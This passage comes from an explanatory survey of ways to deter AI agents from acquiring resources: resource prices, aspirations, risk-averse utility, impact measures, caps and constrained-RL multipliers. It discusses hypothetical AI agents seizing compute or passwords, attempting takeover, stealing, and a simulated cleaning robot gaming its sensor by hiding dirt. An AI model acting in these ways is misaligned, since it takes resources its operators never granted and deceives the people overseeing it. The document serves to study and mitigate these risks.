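All the prices discussed so far are meant to outweigh an agent's instrumental gain. A developer could also try to reduce that gain. One way is to give the agent an aspiration, a level of expected success that it should reach but not try to exceed. Clément Dumas and Jobst Heitzig worked on designs of this kind in *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (2023).

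Suppose the agent aspires to a 0.99 chance of success, which ten units already provide. The extra million units that would raise the chance to 0.9999 have no value to it. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.99 would accept the plan that uses them, but this agent would have to reject that plan or deliberately lower its chance of success to 0.99. It could still seize the million units and waste them, since that plan also gives a 0.99 chance. Even a tiny price on resources would break the tie in favour of the ten-unit plan, as in the first of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems.

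The agent again gains from acquiring resources when it can't reach the aspiration with those it was supplied. If these give it only a 0.6 chance of success on a hard task, extra machines could raise that chance by as much as 0.39. The developer could lower the aspiration to 0.6, but would have to know what the agent can honestly achieve.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving an AI what it wants when that takes few resources. If a model's drive to score well makes it cheat or do sloppy work, satisfying that drive might remove the reason to cheat. According to the article, the AI might also try less hard, though a small amount of training might fix this. Once these preferences were satisfied, more ambitious goals might also start to drive its behavior.

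*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AIs so that each additional dollar or unit of computing is worth less to them than the last. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The proposed utility function for wealth *w*, in dollars, is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*)

where *α* sets the degree of risk aversion. Utility never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes. With *α* at 0.01, $394 gives a utility of about 0.98, so an AI with that much has almost nothing left to gain. It would rather have a 51% chance of receiving $394 for cooperating than a 50% chance of taking over the universe. An AI whose utility rose in proportion to its resources would want roughly half the universe to cooperate.

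Risk aversion alone doesn't deter an acquisition that is certain to succeed, because the AI still prefers more to less. Combined with a price, it limits how much the AI takes. An extra dollar adds about *α*e^(−*αw*) to utility, so if each dollar also costs *λ*, the AI stops when the two are equal, at

*w* = ln(*α*/*λ*)/*α*

With *α* at 0.01 and *λ* at 0.0001, the AI stops at about $461. Without risk aversion, it would take either everything it could or nothing, as in the example of the pink cars.

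An AI that is too risk-averse may steal a small sum rather than take a chance on earning a larger one honestly. Forethought compares a 99% chance of stealing $10 with a 51% chance of earning $394 honestly. With *α* at 0.01, the AI prefers to earn the money, but at a much higher *α*, it values $10 almost as much as any larger sum, so it prefers the more certain theft. Lowering *α* to 0.000001 raises the payment needed to prevent a takeover attempt from $394 to about $3.94 million, which Forethought thinks could still be affordable for a very capable system.

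This approach does less harm to large legitimate tasks than a flat price, because the diminishing value applies only to the AI's own wealth. The operators can pay the AI for completing the wing simulation, and using 5,000 hours on their machines doesn't reduce its wealth. Forethought compares this to hedge funds, which design bonuses so that cautious traders will take sensible risks with the fund's money. The approach would lose this advantage if the AI came to regard the operators' machines as its own.

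It also means giving an AI a preference for resources, which seems at odds with preventing acquisition. Forethought replies that training is likely to produce such a drive anyway, since many training tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so shaping the drive is better than hoping it won't appear. It proposes offering an AI real gambles, such as a choice between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10, rewarding the choices that fit the desired utility function, and letting the AI spend what it wins, subject to safety checks.

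It is uncertain whether this would hold at much higher stakes. In Forethought's initial experiments with language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes generalized substantially. Forethought suggests testing this further by training an AI on prizes below $1,000 and checking its choices with prizes of up to $100,000. But no developer can safely test an AI with a real opportunity to take over the world, and an AI that was nearly certain of success would have little reason to accept a payment it was less sure of receiving.

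## Whether one price can serve both aims

Researchers disagree about whether a single price can stop unwanted resource acquisition and still leave useful work worthwhile. Some think it can if it is applied to the right quantity. Others argue that no flat price suits tasks of very different sizes, or that developers should set limits instead of prices. Much of the disagreement depends on which quantity is measured.

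### One coefficient on the right measure

The best case for a single coefficient comes from work on impact measures, which score how much a plan changes the world or the agent's power. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, worked out how strongly to penalize such a score. (TurnTrout is the pen name of the AI researcher Alex Turner.) Each plan has a utility *u* and an impact *I*, and the agent picks the plan with the highest

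*u* − *I*/*R*

*R* is an allowance for impact. The penalty per unit of impact is 1/*R*, which plays the same role as the resource price *λ*, so a larger allowance means a lower price.

When *R* is close to zero, the agent does nothing or picks the plan with the least impact. When *R* is very large, it picks the plan with the highest utility regardless of impact. Each plan that is ever the best choice is best over one unbroken range of *R*. TurnTrout calls this division of the values of *R* a partition. A plan with more utility and more impact overtakes another once *R* exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility.

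In one of TurnTrout's examples, the impact is hours of work. Mowing a lawn earns $20 in one hour, and a newspaper round earns $45 in four. The round pays $11.25 an hour on average, but someone who values an hour at $10 should still mow the lawn, because the three extra hours bring in only $25, or $8.33 each. The same reasoning led the agent in the wing example to run the rough simulation instead of the full one.

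The main result bounds the gap between the allowance by which the agent does acceptable work and the allowance at which a catastrophic plan could first become its best choice. Let *r* be the smallest impact of any catastrophe divided by the largest impact of any reasonable plan, and let Δ*u* be the difference in utility between the best and worst reasonable plans. If utility always lies between 0 and 1, the second allowance is at least *r*Δ*u* times the first. For example, if every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan and Δ*u* is 0.3, the developer can triple the first allowance before a catastrophic plan could become the best choice.

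Suppose that reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1 and utilities from 0.4 to 0.7. At a price of 0.3 per unit of impact, the best reasonable plan has a net score of at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so it beats every plan with a utility below 0.4. A catastrophe has an impact of at least 10 and a utility of at most 1, so at any price above 0.1 it scores worse than doing nothing. Prices between 0.1 and 0.3 therefore prevent a catastrophe and still allow acceptable work.

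The lower limit, 0.1, is the earlier worst-case price, *V*ₘₐₓ/*a*₀, with a ceiling of 1 and a size of 10. That price stopped every large useful task when the charge was for resources. Here it doesn't stop them, because the measure gives useful plans low scores. To set this price, the developer doesn't need a list of all the available plans or an estimate of how much the agent overvalues the catastrophic ones.

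The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A refined version also uses the utility of the worst reasonable plan, 0.4, and raises the guaranteed factor from 3 to 4.5. The actual range of workable prices can be much wider. If the only options are doing nothing, a reasonable plan worth 0.7 with an impact of 1, and a catastrophe worth 1 with an impact of 10, then every price between 0.033 and 0.7 leads to the reasonable plan.

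### Loosening from a strict start

TurnTrout's procedure is to begin with a very small allowance and increase it slowly until the agent's plan is good enough. The starting point matters because the guarantee covers only how far apart the two allowances are, not where either one lies. A developer who starts at *R* = 1 because it is a round number may already be past the point where a catastrophe is optimal. TurnTrout suggests starting from the impact of making one paperclip and increasing the allowance by that amount each time.

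The size of the steps also matters. In the example, a developer who starts at a price of 5 and keeps halving it reaches 0.31 and then 0.16, which is inside the guaranteed range. A developer who divides by ten each time goes from 0.5 to 0.05 and could skip the range.

The procedure assumes an agent that finds the best plan at its current price, which a trained model may not do. In *Translate-R1*, every penalty strength from 0.05 to 0.3 led to the same low level of tool use, so lowering the penalty within that range would have changed little. Starting with a very high price could also keep a model from trying a resource often enough to learn how to use it.

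### The criterion applied to counts of units

A count of resource units usually can't satisfy the criterion. In the three-plan example, the seizure takes 40 units and the simulation needs 100, so *r* is 0.4. Since Δ*u* can't exceed 1, the guaranteed factor is at most 0.4, so the result provides no useful guarantee.

This doesn't prove that every price will fail, because a workable range exists when the simulation is worth 120, even with *r* still at 0.4. When the simulation is worth 60, a developer who starts with a strict price and loosens it until the simulation runs will make the seizure profitable first.

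The condition is hard to meet for the wing simulation, which needs 5,000 hours of computing. With Δ*u* at 0.3, the criterion guarantees a workable range only if the smallest dangerous acquisition takes more than about 16,700 hours, but stealing an administrator's password might take a few seconds.

### What a better measure would have to count

A better measure would give a low score to running a long job on borrowed machines and a high score to taking control of someone else's. Turner's own proposal, attainable utility preservation, penalizes changes, including improvements, in the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. Seizing a cluster would greatly improve that ability, while running a simulation on supplied machines and then releasing them might hardly change it.

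A related measure, relative reachability, penalizes an agent only for losing options. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, described it on the podcast AXRP (2021). It compares the states the agent can still reach after acting with those it could have reached by doing nothing. In one test, an agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to its starting state, can't distinguish between the routes because none of them allows a return. Relative reachability favours the route that leaves the box movable. But an agent that seized idle machines might lose no options, so this measure would be a poor basis for a charge on acquisition.

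A badly designed measure can even encourage interference. In Krakovna's example, an agent rewarded for keeping as many states reachable as possible has a reason to push sushi off a conveyor belt before a person can eat it, because eating the sushi rules out every other use of it. Comparing the outcome with a world where the agent does nothing removes this incentive, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. Krakovna notes that "doing nothing" is easy to define in a simple grid but not in the real world.

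She also doubts that a measure can be useful without any information about what people value. Developers could supply that information by choosing how the measure represents the world or how heavily it weights different options. Krakovna isn't sure this is easier than teaching an AI human values directly, though she thinks a separate term for low impact could make the reward easier to interpret.

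A fixed price can work well when the measure counts the unwanted behaviour itself. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot on the readings of a cheap sensor. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and the sensor couldn't distinguish the two. With no charge, the trained robot hid two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then charged 2 for each piece hidden, and 2 if the robot was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. A robot trained with these charges hid none and delivered two of the four pieces.

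Hiding a piece of dirt raised the sensor reward by 1, so any price above 1 made hiding it unprofitable. Honest delivery was never charged, so the price had no upper limit, as with the reset button in Metoyer's experiment.

However, the second robot also trained for longer, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest delivery. In an earlier version, the training program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the robot trained without the price. The demonstrations may therefore have mattered as much as the price. Osei also trained and tested the robots on only one layout.

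### Whether unequal tasks rule out a flat price

Feng and colleagues conclude from their 1/*L* bound that no flat price suits both short and long problems, so they argue that the price must vary with difficulty. When they removed both this price and the supplied openings from PACE, accuracy on MATH500 was 96% at the easiest of the five difficulty levels and 7% at the hardest.

The argument assumes that every correct answer earns a reward of 1. If a 12,000-token problem earned 24 and a 500-token problem earned 1, both would break even at 0.002 per token, and the difference in length would no longer matter. A developer could also give larger jobs larger rewards. But like doubling the reward for the simulation, this fails if the seized machines improve the agent's chances on the large job itself.

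Acquisition can also benefit the agent much more than padding does. Padding adds little or nothing to the chance of a correct answer, so even a small price makes it a net loss. To deter acquisition, a price may have to outweigh a substantial gain.

A single price can work even when tasks need very different amounts of resources. Suppose two tasks are each worth 1 and need 500 and 12,000 units. The larger one breaks even at a price of about 0.000083 per unit. If seizing 1,000 extra units would raise the agent's chance of success on some task worth 1 by five percentage points, the gain is 0.00005 per unit. A price of 0.00007 then deters the seizure and leaves both tasks worthwhile. If just 100 seized units brought the same gain, the price would have to exceed 0.0005 to deter the seizure, and the larger task would be charged more than 6. Whether a single price works depends on how much a seized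 unit is worth compared with a unit spent on the largest useful task.

Feng and colleagues' conclusion is hard to avoid when rewards are capped and jobs keep getting larger. With a cap of 1 and a deterrent price of 0.0005 per unit, any job that needs more than 2,000 units costs more than the maximum reward, however much people want it done.

Exempting supplied machines from the price, as described earlier, avoids penalizing jobs that run on them. The token experiments can't make a similar exemption, because they count necessary and redundant tokens together. So the argument against a flat price is strong when the price covers total use, but much weaker when it covers only acquisition.

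It also doesn't show that pricing by difficulty is the only remedy. Feng and colleagues write that a price proportional to the solve rate satisfies their bound, but their reasoning shows only that the price and the bound both tend to fall as problems get harder. On long, hard problems, PACE's factor can be far above the bound, which is harmless only because the factor applies to normalized length.

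### A plan that only a cap selects

A more basic objection is that a price is the wrong tool. Suppose an agent can do nothing, carry out a plan worth 0.4 that uses 5 units, or carry out a plan worth 1 that uses 10 units. The operators supplied only 5 units and the other 5 belong to someone else, so the operators want the agent to choose the 5-unit plan. The table gives the net reward from each option.

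| Price per unit | Do nothing | 5-unit plan | 10-unit plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.09 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.11 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.10 |

The middle plan beats doing nothing only at prices below 0.08, and at those prices the 10-unit plan is better still. At 0.1 the agent switches from the 10-unit plan to doing nothing, so no flat price selects the middle plan, although a cap of 5 units does. Operations researchers found the same problem when they used prices to allocate resources.

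*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, describes a similar example in which each penalty either fails to enforce the limit or keeps the system further inside it than necessary, which lowers performance. It adds that penalties take a lot of effort to tune and let the system trade away a firm requirement.

In the comments on TurnTrout's article, Donald Hobson made a related case for caps. He imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would probably involve taking over the universe. No ordinary price would outweigh that much utility, but a cap would exclude the plan. TurnTrout replied that the criterion assumes utility between 0 and 1, so such a plan can't arise. That answers the objection only if the agent's rewards have a ceiling.

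TurnTrout also acknowledged that the criterion is simpler for a cap. If catastrophes have ten times the impact of reasonable plans, the developer can loosen a cap tenfold before it allows a catastrophe, while a price is guaranteed to stay safe only up to a threefold loosening. TurnTrout still prefers the price because it tends to postpone catastrophes further. In the earlier example with one reasonable plan and one catastrophe, a cap allows the catastrophe at an allowance of 10, but under a price the catastrophe becomes optimal only at an allowance above 30. The agent already gets 0.7 from the reasonable plan, and the remaining 0.3 doesn't justify nine more units of impact until the price is very low.

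Neither a price nor a cap on units makes up for a bad measure, since both treat the simulation and the seizure alike. A cap also has to be enforced, because limiting the supplied machines to five doesn't stop an agent from taking a sixth from someone else.

### Adjusting the price to meet a limit

Developers don't have to choose a price in advance. They can set a limit on resource use and let the training program adjust the price, or multiplier, until the agent meets it. Written for a resource limit *B*, the usual rule is

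*λ*ₖ₊₁ = max(0, *λ*ₖ + *η*(*n*ₖ − *B*))

where *n*ₖ is the agent's average use in round *k* and *η* sets the size of each adjustment. The price rises when the agent uses too much and falls when it uses less than the limit allows.

In the middle-plan example, suppose the limit is 5 units, *η* is 0.003 and the price starts at zero. The agent chooses the 10-unit plan, which exceeds the limit by 5, so the price rises by 0.015 each round. After seven rounds it is 0.105, and the agent does nothing. The price then falls to 0.09, and the agent returns to the 10-unit plan. From then on it alternates between the 10-unit plan and doing nothing, and never chooses the middle plan. In the long run it averages 5 units of use and earnings of 0.5, which is more than the middle plan would have earned.

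An average limit may be good enough for an electricity bill, but not when the extra five units belong to someone else, because the agent takes them in half of the rounds. An average limit of five acquired units per task would also permit a single seizure of 5,000 units every thousand tasks.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues analysed this kind of switching in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their simplest example, an agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

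No fixed set of rewards can train an agent to behave this way. Suppose time at the base earns 1. If time at each site earns less than 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the sites. If one site earns more than 1 and more than the other, the agent stays at that site. If all three earn 1, every behaviour earns the same, so training does not favour the right one.

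Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' solution is to include the current multipliers in what the agent observes, train it to act well under many values of them, and keep adjusting them while it operates. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent's long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and that its performance comes close to the best possible when the adjustments are small. In a larger test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met the requirements.

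Ordinary methods adjust the multipliers and the policy together during training. In the simple example, the policy took about 8,000 further rounds to respond after a multiplier crossed the point where the agent should have changed its behaviour. The developer also can't just stop training and deploy the current policy, because the requirements hold only on average over a sequence of different policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method therefore requires metering to continue after deployment, whereas an ordinary resource price applies only during training.

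Other methods enforce a limit within each run. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows the agent how much it has used and reduces its reward when it exceeds the limit. Because the penalty depends on actual rather than expected use, developers can also limit how often the agent exceeds it, or how bad the worst cases are. In benchmark tests, the method earned more reward than leading alternatives, kept within limits better, or did both.

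The strictest version makes the reward minus infinity once the agent exceeds its budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) attributes this version to Sootla and colleagues and uses a bounded penalty instead. This makes it possible to prove how quickly the agent learns, but the agent can still exceed its budget.

As the infinite penalty shows, a cap can be a price that is zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it. The middle-plan example needs only a much milder schedule. If the first five units are free and each further unit costs 0.15, the 10-unit plan nets 0.25, so the agent chooses the middle plan, which nets 0.4. The weakness comes from charging the same amount for every unit, and a developer can fix it without giving up prices. Unlike a true cap, though, this schedule requires the developer to estimate the gain per extra unit, here 0.12,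 and charge more than that beyond the limit.

Osei proved that capping misbehaviour has a similar benefit. In the cleaning task, the increase in sensor reward always equals the number of pieces of dirt delivered plus the number hidden or left undelivered. If the developer ends each episode before more than *K* pieces can be hidden or left undelivered, the robot always delivers at least the increase in sensor reward minus *K*. A fixed price doesn't guarantee this for a single episode. Osei didn't train a robot with the cap, and the proof depends on the robot carrying only one piece of dirt at a time.

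### Do safe and useful settings overlap?

Turner also asked critics why they were pessimistic about impact measures, after Oliver Habryka, who had assessed a grant for Turner's research, said he doubted that such measures would bring much progress on the core problems of AI alignment. The replies are in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*.

One contributor argued that telling an AI to score high on a goal and low on a cost works only if developers have specified both correctly. Another expected real-world impact measures to register mostly things people don't care about, such as heat and the positions of air molecules. Small actions also have large and unpredictable consequences, as when taking a different route to work may change which children are born. A measure that ignores hard-to-predict effects may give an agent a reason to cause them on purpose. But if the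 measure includes them, almost every action has a high impact, and a penalty that stops dangerous plans will stop harmless ones too.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah doubts more generally that an impact measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful work. He expects a strong trade-off between the first two properties and useful work.

A resource price avoids some of these problems because it counts machine-hours, not air molecules or unborn children. But it illustrates Shah's trade-off. Counting machine-hours requires no information about human values, but a price high enough to be certain to deter large seizures also stops large useful jobs. Exempt lists, judges and separate meters for acquired units can restore some of the lost work by adding information about which uses people approve of.

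Turner's criterion gives one condition under which safe and useful settings overlap. The pessimists claim, in effect, that no measure simple enough to write down will meet it. The question remains open because Turner doesn't provide a measure shown to keep real catastrophes ten times as far away as real work, and Shah expects his three-way conflict but hasn't proved it.

Some of the pessimism concerns a lower standard of safety. One contributor observed that a measure might prevent catastrophes but still allow serious lesser harms. People could then justify using the AI to reduce even greater risks, but not for ordinary purposes such as inventing a better product. A price that deters only large seizures of resources has the same limitation, as in the earlier example with diminishing returns.

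Even if the safe settings and the useful ones overlap, someone has to choose a safe one. A critic in the same debate compared the coefficient to a slider with safety at one end and capability at the other, and thought it unwise to rely on people to set it well. Turner listed a similar concern, that one developer who makes the penalty too weak or removes it could undo the caution of all the others.

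In Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, a podcast recorded in 2020, Shah and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris broadly agreed on how large the costs of safer methods would be, but not on whether competing developers would accept them. Shlegeris imagined a gradual race in which a company that held back its new system for a year would fall behind its rivals in profits. Shah was more hopeful about both regulation and voluntary restraint. He pointed to Waymo, which had deployed self-driving cars more slowly than its competitors, mostly, he believed, because of safety concerns.

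The commercial pressure on developers to lower the price depends partly on the measure. When the simulation is worth 60, a developer who charges 0.9 per unit can't offer it to customers, but a rival who charges 0.5 can. When it is worth 120, both can offer it, and the stricter developer gives up only what the seizure would have brought. The pressure is therefore strongest when no workable range exists, and lowering the price then also makes the seizure profitable.
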